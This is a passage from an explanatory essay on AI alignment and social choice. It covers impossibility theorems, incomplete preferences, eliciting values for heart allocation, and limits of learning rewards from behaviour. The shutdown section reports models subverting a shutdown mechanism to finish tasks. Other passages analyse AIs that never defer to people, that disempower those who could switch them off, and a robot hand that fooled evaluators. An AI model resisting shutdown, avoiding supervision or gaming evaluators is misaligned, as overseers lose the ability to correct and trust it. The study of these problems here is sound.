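Each condition sounds reasonable, but no complete and transitive ranking of populations satisfies all four. To see why, consider four populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at welfare 100 |
| Q | the same million at 101, plus 199 million at 1 |
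| R | 200 million people at 2 |
| S | 200 million people at 3 |

Suppose P is good enough for Quality to apply, and 199 million extra people are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply. Q is at least as good as P by Dominance Addition, R is at least as good as Q by Inequality Aversion, and S is better than R by Egalitarian Dominance. So S is better than P. But welfare of 3 is very low, so P is at least as good as S by Quality, which is a contradiction. Unlike Arrow's theorem about voting, this result holds even when everyone's welfare can be compared exactly.

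Eckersley proposed leaving some of these comparisons open, and proved that an AI must leave at least two conditions unsettled in any cycle of this kind. If it declines only to compare P with Q, the other three conditions require it to rank P at least as high as S, S above R, and R at least as high as Q. By transitivity, it then ranks P above Q after all. It could instead rank S above R and R at least as high as Q, and leave P unranked against all three.

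Eckersley also considered an AI that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a cycle of n conditions, that chance is at least 1/n.

The theorem still applies to an objective learned from people if that objective ranks every outcome. But the theorem shows only that an exact objective must violate one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept this and reject Quality, holding that a big enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into an AI while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. That seems right for a system that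 shapes future populations. It applies less to a hospital comparing treatments for the same patients, because the contradiction depends on adding people.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful AIs with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved this, and the exception is large. If having more computers scores higher under every one of an AI's utility functions, the AI would rank getting more above getting fewer despite its uncertainty. People who can switch the AI off threaten all of those objectives, so the exception covers them.

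### An assistant that can ask

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing their utility function. The AI first estimates the function from some of the person's choices. It then thinks of a new action. It can take the action immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the AI off.

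One of their examples is an AI that handles refund requests for an online shop. Compared with doing nothing, a refund is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the employee in charge, so an immediate refund has an expected value of 2. Deferring to an employee who always judges correctly is worth 5, because the employee blocks the bad refunds. If the employee makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.2. If they do so 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.8, which is less than 2, so the AI acts without asking.

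Suppose the AI treats its estimate of 2 as certain. It has nothing to learn from the employee, and even a 10% chance that the employee makes a mistake lowers the value of deferring to 1.8. Benavoli and colleagues proved that an AI without uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible person. They also simulated 1,000 utility functions, giving the AI 30 noisy choices each time, and found that an AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred.

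Uncertainty about what a person wants therefore gives the AI a reason to ask them. If the AI also allows for incomplete preferences, it won't mistake someone who can't rank two options for someone whose judgments are unreliable. The non-Archimedean utilities in the paper's title give some goals strict priority over others, so an order to shut down can outweigh any amount of other work.

### Forced comparisons

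Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. These people usually have to pick one, even if they find the answers incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, mixes them in proportions that vary slightly from one decision to the next.

The hospital's committee might do this by using a different value for life with the disability each time. At 0.7, B scores 0.72 and A scores 0.71, but at 0.8, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.73. The committee could therefore choose B on Monday and A on Tuesday without changing its views. An AI that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes, and if it is also certain of its own estimate, it will have no reason to defer to the committee.

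Fitting a single utility function to forced choices can also create a ranking that nobody holds. If the committee picks A half the time and B half the time, the function will rate them as equally good. It will then rank A+, a slightly improved A, above B, even though the small-improvement test showed that the committee does not prefer A+ to B. An AI that maximises this function will choose A+ over B every time.

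Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start". That claim is broader than their proof supports, because the proof assumes one particular way of resolving hard choices. Their result that the AI always avoids supervision applies only to an AI with no uncertainty, and an uncertain AI may still consult someone whose answers vary. The invented preference for A+ seems the more serious problem, because more data of the same kind would make the AI more confident in it.

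The remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options. In a demonstration that allowed this answer, Benavoli and colleagues' method recovered the shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices. Being torn between two values is different from not knowing or not minding. Eckersley noted that existing systems had treated "I don't know" as no information and "I don't mind" as a sign that the options were about equally good.

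Benavoli and colleagues can guarantee less when some options are unranked. Their guarantee is then only that deferring to a person who judges reliably is "never dominated", meaning no other action is better under every utility function. Suppose there are two utility functions, and an action is 5 points better than doing nothing under one and 1 point worse under the other. The person can't rank the two options and leaves things as they are. Taking the action without asking isn't dominated either, so it is also allowed under the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues have the AI take no action when its options are incomparable, but this is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the ranking.

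### Strict priority

People can also specify less by putting their values in strict order of importance. The AI compares options by the most important value and considers the next one only if there is a tie. This can rank every pair of options without anyone having to say how much of one value is worth giving up for another. The ordering violates Continuity, because no improvement in a lower value can make up for even a tiny chance of losing a higher one.

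Benavoli and colleagues apply strict priority to shutting down an AI. They cite an experiment in which leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Suppose an AI's utility function gives 100 points for obeying a shutdown order and 1 point for each finished task. With 101 tasks left, the AI scores higher by disobeying. Giving more points for obedience only raises the number of tasks at which this happens, and giving infinite points makes all obedient options equally good, however well the AI does its tasks. Under strict priority, the AI first obeys and then does its tasks as well as it can.

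The top value has to be obedience to shutdown orders rather than shutdown itself, because an AI that valued being shut down would try to cause it. An AI trained on people's choices can easily fail to learn this difference. If the data don't record whether anyone had ordered a shutdown, the AI learns only whether people usually preferred one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the priority of obedience and learning only the preferences about tasks.

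Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published on 14 September 2026, puts human control first. It places predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy, Gibson reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). The code overrides users' preferences, and neither users nor operators can lift its red lines, which include a ban on helping with cyberattacks. The models must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and any AI they delegate work to must also honour shutdown instructions. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

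An order of priority like this is much easier to write than a utility function, but it can go wrong when risks are small. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, an AI whose highest rule is not to kill might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive has some chance of killing someone. Two plans also rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the lower values would hardly ever affect the choice. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

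A designer might tell the AI to ignore differences in risk of less than 0.1 percentage points. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.16% | 3 |

The AI prefers plan 2 to plan 1 and plan 3 to plan 2, because each is more useful than the last and the differences in risk are too small to count. But it prefers plan 1 to plan 3, because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count. Someone could move the AI around this cycle indefinitely, charging a small fee for each swap. Treating every risk below 0.1% as acceptable would prevent the cycle, but the designer would have to choose that limit by weighing risk against usefulness, which strict priority was meant to avoid.

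### The money pump

Economists call a series of trades that exploits someone in this way a money pump. Incomplete preferences seem to allow one even without a cycle. Suppose an AI buys treatments for the hospital and has a contract for A+. A supplier offers to replace it with B, and the AI may accept because it has no preference between the two. The supplier then offers A in place of B, and the AI may accept for the same reason. It now has A, which is worse than the A+ it started with. It would pay to get A+ back, and the supplier could then repeat the trades.

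Some AI safety researchers have used arguments like this to predict that advanced AIs will have complete preferences and maximise a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false. This one assumes that an AI with no preference between two options might take either, whatever it did before. The AI can instead follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it refuses A and keeps B.

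This rule never requires the AI to refuse an offer it prefers to what it has. Suppose it has B and someone offers it C, which it prefers. If C were worse than an option A that the AI had turned down earlier, then by transitivity B would also be worse than A, and the rule would have kept the AI from ending up with B.

The rule requires an AI to remember the options it has turned down, so two AIs with the same values and the same options can act differently if one of them used to have A+. If one agent swaps A+ for B and another, unaware of this, swaps B for A, the hospital still ends up with A, which is worse than A+. A company that runs many agents would need a shared record of every option they have turned down.

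The AI also has to plan ahead by comparing whole sequences of trades. Suppose it has A, and the supplier will exchange A for B today and B for A+ tomorrow. If the AI keeps A today, it misses the chance to get A+, but it hasn't broken the rule, because nobody had offered it A+ yet.

Following the rule also makes the AI act as if it ranked some of the unranked options. After giving up A+ for B, it treats A as worse than B, although its values rank neither above the other. The order of the supplier's offers affects which options the AI treats as ranked, and in what order. An AI that starts with A+ and accepts B will keep B when offered A, while an AI that starts with B may accept A and then exchange it for A+. The AI's values rank neither B nor A+ above the other, but the supplier has influenced which one the hospital gets.

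A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found Completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacks it. Large institutions are a partial example. The European Union is powerful and useful, but any one of its governments can block sanctions by objecting. The EU therefore acts as if it had a set of utility functions that must agree.

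### When nothing ranks the options

Eckersley lists several things an AI could do when it can't rank its options, but considers none of them ideal. The AI could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie.

Doing nothing is safest when the present situation is acceptable. A shop loses little if its AI leaves a refund undecided overnight. But for a hospital patient, getting neither treatment may be worse than getting either A or B under every utility function, in which case the ranking rules out doing nothing.

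The AI can also narrow its options before choosing, and Benavoli and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first keeps every option that no other option beats under all the functions. The second keeps only options that are best under at least one function. If the city is choosing between the clinic, the park and the small project, the first method keeps all three, while the second discards the small project, the only one that gives something to both sides. The designer's choice of method can therefore affect whether the AI considers compromises.

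The more utility functions the AI has to satisfy, the more often it will be unable to rank two options. If ten functions ranked pairs of options independently, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Real people's values overlap far more than this, but a designer who adds a function for every view in a large population may end up with an AI that depends almost entirely on its default.

Asking people works well when they know something about the case that the AI doesn't. If the ethics committee is still torn between A+ and B, asking again will only force a choice. The committee then has to make just one comparison between available treatments, but the AI shouldn't record the answer as a lasting preference.

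Hudson's scoring method needs a complete ranking, so a committee that wants to use it must decide how to break such ties before it consults the predictors. For example, it could agree to choose the treatment with fewer deaths whenever its utility functions disagree. But this rule can produce a cycle, because a third treatment could be better than the chosen one under every function and still lose the tie-break to the rejected one by causing more deaths. Always valuing life with the disability at 0.75 would avoid cycles, but the committee would then have to settle on an exact number, which it had been unable to do.

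## Eliciting values by questions in a heart transplant study

The hospital's committee could not name an exact value for life with a disability. But people in that position can often say which of two outcomes they prefer, and a computer can work out the value from enough of these answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States.

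### Comparing results instead of patients

Earlier questionnaires about organ allocation asked people which of two patients should get an organ, or which attribute of a patient should count more. For example, the US transplant network has asked participants whether blood type or distance matters more when ranking candidates. It set the weights in its scoring system for lungs this way, and is considering a similar system for hearts.

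Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who gives the heart to the sicker patient probably wants fewer people to die while waiting. But very sick patients may live only a short time after a transplant, so a policy that always favours them can gain fewer years of life. A respondent comparing two patients cannot see how large this effect is across the country, but a simulation can estimate it.

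The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole allocation policies. With the help of clinical experts, they settled on six features:

- the years of life gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
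- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, for example because they have blood type O
- the average distance that a heart travels

In each question, the respondent compares two sets of results and picks one or answers "too close to call". In one question, the first option gained 9.7 years of life per heart and the second gained 10.4. The second also had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from distressed communities.

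Hudson's principal has a similar task, but the transplant questions are easier because each option is a single set of results rather than a probability distribution.

### Choosing the next question

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six results, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, and the algorithm has to find them. Every answer rules out some weights, so a good question rules out many whichever way the person answers.

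Suppose only life years and waiting-list survival mattered. The weight on life years could be anything from 0 to 1, so the algorithm first tests 0.5. It offers a choice between 1.7 more years of life per heart and 5 percentage points more survival, each a tenth of its scale. Someone who prefers the life years must give them a weight above 0.5. The next question tests 0.75 by offering 0.85 years against 7.5 percentage points. After five answers, the remaining range is 1/32 wide.

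With six features, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region. In its first phase, the algorithm finds a central point in what remains of this region. It then constructs two options that are equally good under the central weights and differ along the direction in which the region is longest. The respondent's choice between them cuts the region near its centre.

This works well in practice, but it can stall and isn't guaranteed to finish within a given number of questions. If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, a second phase takes over. It starts with millions of candidate sets of results, spaced so that a person's favourite gives a close estimate of their weights, whatever those weights are. The algorithm ranks a random sample of the candidates by asking the person pairwise questions. It then uses the ranking and the earlier answers to discard the other candidates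 that cannot be the favourite. If the answers are consistent, each round discards at least half of the candidates on average.

In simulations, the combination needed fewer questions than either phase alone. One rival method needed about as few, but the combination had 30% less error when the simulated answers were noisy. Handling noise matters because the first phase deliberately asks about options that its best guess rates as equal, which people find hardest to compare.

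### Why a weighted sum

As with the city's two bridges, a weighted sum can't express some reasonable views, such as caring about fairness between communities only once survival passes a certain level.

Zilberstein and colleagues give a theoretical reason for accepting this limit. If all we know is that people never mind an improvement in any feature, the number of questions needed to find the option with the highest total utility for two people can grow exponentially with the number of features. In their proof, each person is satisfied only by certain combinations of half the features, and finding one that satisfies both can require checking a large share of the combinations. There are 184,756 of these combinations with 20 features but only 20 with six, so the theorem is a weaker reason for using weights here than for the city with 20 features.

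Better evidence comes from ten more randomly chosen questions that each participant answered after the algorithm finished. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those of "too close to call". Many of the errors were on close comparisons. Accuracy rises to 93.6% if a prediction also counts as correct when the weights favour the wrong option by no more than 0.1.

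That margin is wide. With the average participant's weights, the second option in the example above is better by only about 0.08, so a wrong prediction for that question would count as correct, although the options differ by 692 deaths a year.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which tried to predict the held-out answers. The best model got 73.1% right, or 79.2% when it also had the person's fitted weights. Predictions from the weights alone were right 82.3% of the time. Each percentage covers 130 questions, so the last two figures differ by only four answers. The comparison gives no reason to prefer a more complicated method in this study. But it can't show that people's values are weighted sums, because the models, two of which were small, may have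 made poor use of the explanations.

### Twenty-six people and a transplant policy

Twenty-six people finished the questionnaire. They needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8, not counting the ten extra ones. Another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average, and the researchers left them out.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and searched for an allocation policy with a high score under the average. They first computed the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of which donors and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without such knowledge, and tested it in a simulation of the rest of 2019:

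| | Average weight | Current US policy | New policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
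| Average miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The new policy reaches 95% of the best utility attainable in hindsight, and current practice reaches 66%. These percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. If every utility were 1 point higher, they would be 98% and 89%. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between current practice and the hindsight optimum, a figure that does not depend on the zero point.

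Most of the improvement comes from life years. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain has a utility of 0.430 and achieves more than nine-tenths of the improvement. The new policy is also better than current practice on every feature except distance, and would still have the higher utility if all six weights were equal. The exact weights therefore mattered little for this comparison. Accurate predictions mattered more, because the simulation estimates life years with a statistical model. A policy that relies on these estimates will look better than it is if it favours patients whose benefit the model overestimates.

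The utility in the table comes from 26 people whom the researchers reached through academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. They are not a representative sample of the public or of patients waiting for a heart, and a different group might weight the six features differently. The utility also leaves out all other features, such as quality of life after the operation.

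A transplant authority with ten candidate policies and reliable forecasts of their results wouldn't need the weights, because it could find its favourite in nine comparisons, fewer than most participants in the study answered. Weights become useful when a computer has to search through far more policies than anyone could compare, or when the authority wants to revise its policy regularly without asking everyone again.

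### Behaviour without questions

The study covered a narrow subject, and experts had already identified its features. But nobody could answer a separate questionnaire for every area of life in which an AI might act. A common alternative is to infer people's values from what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's values. They describe a person as a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's errors of reasoning. An observer sees only the actions, and these are compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

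Suppose a surgeon turns down every heart that comes from far away. The surgeon may want patients to live but overestimate the danger of long journeys. Or the surgeon may make no mistakes and simply value turning down distant hearts. Or the surgeon may want the exact opposite and always pick the worst way to get it. All three explanations fit everything the surgeon does, so we can't tell which is right by observing more of the surgeon's choices.

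When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person, and found that choosing the simplest account doesn't help identify the person's values. The account in which people want exactly what they do is among the simplest, because it needs no description of their biases. Reversing both the values and the planner, the process that turns values into actions, adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of human biases is longer than the absurd ones.

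A cautious AI could instead choose whatever does best under the worst reward function that fits the feedback, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This helps once the feedback has ruled out most reward functions, but feedback rules out none of them without an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point to an earlier theorem showing that, in this case, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

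Inferring people's values from their choices requires assumptions about what they want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and note that people must already share some, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. The transplant study's normative assumption is that answers follow fixed weights apart from small errors. Its algorithm would therefore give distance a weight near zero for a participant who never looked at that row, just as it would for someone who looked and didn't care.

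According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists cannot use choices alone to separate what people value from what they expect to happen and how much they discount the future, because choices depend on all three. Beliefs are easier to recover when the values are known, for example if a player who serves in a match gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The transplant questions instead state the results as facts, so only the values are left to find.

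People who are still learning what works reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if we know only that someone's choices become nearly optimal over time, we can generally infer which action they prefer in each situation, but not how they rank the others.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about inferring values that people haven't shown or stated. Few people have had a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can guess that they wouldn't want one, because they value their health. An AI that knows some basic values and how the world works could infer many others, so it would learn much more from a short questionnaire. It would still need to know the basic values, and people may value something only because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke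 if they wrongly think that smoking is almost harmless.

Having a person choose among honest predictions largely avoids these problems. The choice takes effect directly, so nobody needs to work out which values explain it. The predictors sometimes have to foresee the choice, as when a city searches 1,024 plans by halving the list. But they can do this without separating the person's values from their mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who predicts behaviour perfectly. The smoker would also see a forecast of the damage before deciding. Reasoning errors can still lead to a bad choice, but they don't become part of an AI's goal.

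### What the evaluator believed

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems did, and those ratings depend on what the evaluators think happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as if it had grasped the ball.

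Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed was happening. If we know the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, we learn from the positive rating that grasping the ball is good, but we learn nothing about hovering in front of it.

Their theory assumes that an evaluator's rating is the sum of the values they assign to the features they believe are present. Suppose an evaluator gives valid code 2 points and subtracts 5 for a security flaw. If they don't notice the flaw in a valid program, they will give it 2 points. A developer who assumes the evaluator saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter to the evaluator. Even if the developer knows the evaluator missed it, the rating can't show how the evaluator values flaws, because it is consistent with any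 value, including a positive one.

Suppose the evaluator also gives −3 points to a valid program with a flaw they do notice. The developer can then work out that a flaw lowers the score by 5 points, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first program. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears whenever the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate all the features that matter.

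A developer rarely knows what evaluators believed or which features they had in mind. Lang and Forré propose estimating both with large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the proposal.

Honest predictions address the same problem more directly, because a forecast that mentions the flaw corrects the person's belief before they choose. As with the stolen diamond and the false camera picture, this works only if someone eventually finds out about the flaw.

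### Close calls and hidden differences

Evaluators can also miss the fact that matters even when they have all the facts. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. In both cases people split about evenly, and standard methods rate the options as about equally good.

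Xing models an answer as depending on the real difference in value, multiplied by how much attention the comparison gets, plus any habit such as preferring the first option. If attention is the same for every pair and habits play no part, the standard method still ranks the options correctly. If attention varies, it can fail even when most people are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three options and C the worst:

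| Comparison | Share who choose the better option |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 88% |

B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantages are not. The usual statistical model, which assigns one score to each option, ranks B first because B wins the most comparisons overall. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct this. Xing proved that choice data alone is not enough to separate value, attention and habit. Xing also found cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. These cycles were too large to be due to chance, and no single set of scores can reproduce them.

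In the transplant study, the algorithm treats "too close to call" as a sign that two options have nearly equal utility. A participant who was tired of comparing six rows of numbers might have given the same answer. The algorithm would then have ruled out correct weights.

People choosing among honest predictions have this problem just as much. The hurried reader of the 200 small accident risks is an example. One remedy is the second opinion mechanism's challenger, who looks for details that would change the person's choice.

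### Wishes with conditions

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short survey answers from 75 countries, in which people described in their own words how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People who asked for truth meant different things by it, such as expert consensus, a range of views, or facts that people may not like.

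Many of the wishes came with conditions. One respondent wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others accepted some behaviours only on request, or wanted an AI to behave differently with children. Respondents also wanted an AI never to do some things, under any circumstances. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that asking people to choose between two answers loses these distinctions.

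This is right about a single choice, which doesn't reveal whether the person was applying a general rule or an exception. But a developer can learn some conditions from many choices by recording what the user asked for and including cases with and without that request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not train a model to see how much it would miss. The survey also asked people how an AI should adapt to different contexts, which invited conditional answers, so it can't show how often people would express such wishes unprompted.

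The researchers also checked the factual claims in 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. In two of these conversations, the user picked the answer with the most errors. A developer who relied only on those choices would not learn that people want the truth.

Conditions are less of a problem when someone chooses among honest predictions, because they know the situation and can make their own exceptions. A hospital that normally puts survival first can make an exception for a patient who has refused aggressive treatment, even if it hadn't written that exception down beforehand. Conditions are harder to handle when people choose a standing policy, as in the transplant study, because the policy will apply to cases they haven't seen. They can still ask for forecasts of how it would affect particular groups.

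### When the questions shape the answers

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often form them while answering. They review decades of experiments in psychology and economics, including the famous finding that people are more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Preferences also change with the order of the questions, and with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong view before.

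The transplant study reduces one of these effects by showing survival rates together with the number of deaths, but it could still be open to others. The algorithm picks each question based on earlier answers, so one mistaken answer can lead two people with the same values to see different questions. People may also form a habit over forty choices in a row, such as looking at life years first. The ten extra questions came immediately afterwards and in the same format, so they can't distinguish a lasting value from such a habit. Asking the same people again a month later, with the rows in a different order, would be a better test.

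The answers are still informative. If participants had made up every preference on the spot, their weights could not have predicted four in five of their later choices between options. But the algorithm's target precision of 0.05 describes only how closely it fits consistent answers. A person's weights might still change by more than 0.05 if someone worded the questions differently.

This can happen even when predictions are honest. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" are the same forecast and get the same score, but a hospital may accept the treatment after reading one and reject it after reading the other. The hospital can ask for both wordings before it decides. If its preference still changes with the wording, it doesn't have the stable ranking of forecasts that Hudson's theorem requires.

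## Combining the values of many people

A group can lack a stable ranking of forecasts even when each of its members has one. Suppose three councillors, Dora, Eli and Fay, are choosing between a clinic, a library and a park. Honest predictors give each project a 50% chance of success. A failed project is worth nothing to anyone, and the councillors value a successful one as follows:

| | Clinic | Library | Park |
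|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fay | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dora and Fay prefer the clinic to the library, Dora and Eli prefer the library to the park, and Eli and Fay prefer the park to the clinic. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785 (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014).

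The forecasts are already honest, so better ones would not help. Hudson's zero-sum rule leads a principal to the action they most prefer, but the proof assumes the principal has complete and transitive preferences over forecasts. This council has no most preferred action, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Hudson did not prove this; it is an inference from the theorem's assumptions.

The council could still decide by voting in a fixed order. If it compares the clinic with the library and then the winner with the park, it builds the park. If it starts with the library and the park, it builds the clinic. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the project.

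False forecasts can also survive under such a procedure. Suppose the council starts with the clinic and the library, and two predictors both report a 30% chance of success for the clinic when the true chance is 50%. The clinic is now worth 0.9 to Dora and the library is worth 1.0, so Dora votes with Eli for the library, which then beats the park. If one predictor corrects the forecast to 50%, the council believes the more favourable report and builds the park instead. Both predictors told the truth about the park, so they tie, and the one who corrected the forecast gains nothing. A predictor could get the clinic built only by reporting more than 75%, but that is further from the truth than 30%, so that predictor would lose.

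Cycles disappear if the options lie along a single line, such as amounts to spend on a hospital, and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of such voters, the majority's ranking is transitive and puts the median voter's favourite first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group closer to this pattern. But forecasts usually differ in several ways at once, such as deaths, disabilities and costs, and people may not agree on how to arrange them along a single line.

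### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. If there are more than two options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking satisfies all five of these conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
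- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Many other methods fail the last, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

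| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A method called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, so B wins. Each option wins under one of the three methods, so the choice of method determines the winner. The Borda count ranks C above B even though 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C, and B would win if A were not an option.

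Voters can exploit this by submitting false rankings. If two of the nine voters who rank B first falsely put C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins. Scoring rules reward predictors for honest forecasts, but they don't reward group members for reporting their values honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a more general theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Under any method that accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner, lets at least three options win and has no dictator, a voter can in some situations get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

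A group might try to escape Arrow's theorem by asking for less than a full ranking. Gibbard examined methods that keep Arrow's other conditions but require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, not its ties. Under every such method, some fixed set of people get their way when they all agree, and each of them can veto any change they oppose. The European Union's rule for sanctions works much like this.

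### Harsanyi's theorem

Rankings don't show how much people care. The economist John Harsanyi started instead from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which represent people's preferences over lotteries. The theorem he proved in 1955 assumes that the preferences of every member, and of the group, satisfy the expected utility axioms. It also assumes a condition on agreement. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better for the group if it is also better for someone.

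The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For each member, the utility of a fair coin toss between two options is the average of the two options' utilities. The same must hold for the group. The formula that combines the members' utilities must therefore preserve these averages, which means it can't curve and must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

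A council that adopts such a sum has complete and transitive preferences that also satisfy Independence, so it meets the requirements of Hudson's mechanisms. If Dora, Eli and Fay count equally, each project's success is worth a total of 6, so the cycle disappears and the council builds whichever project is most likely to succeed.

But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that the original result lets some people count for more than others, and that equal weights require a further assumption. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the theorem concerns a single set of individual preferences, so it leaves open how the weights should change if those preferences change.

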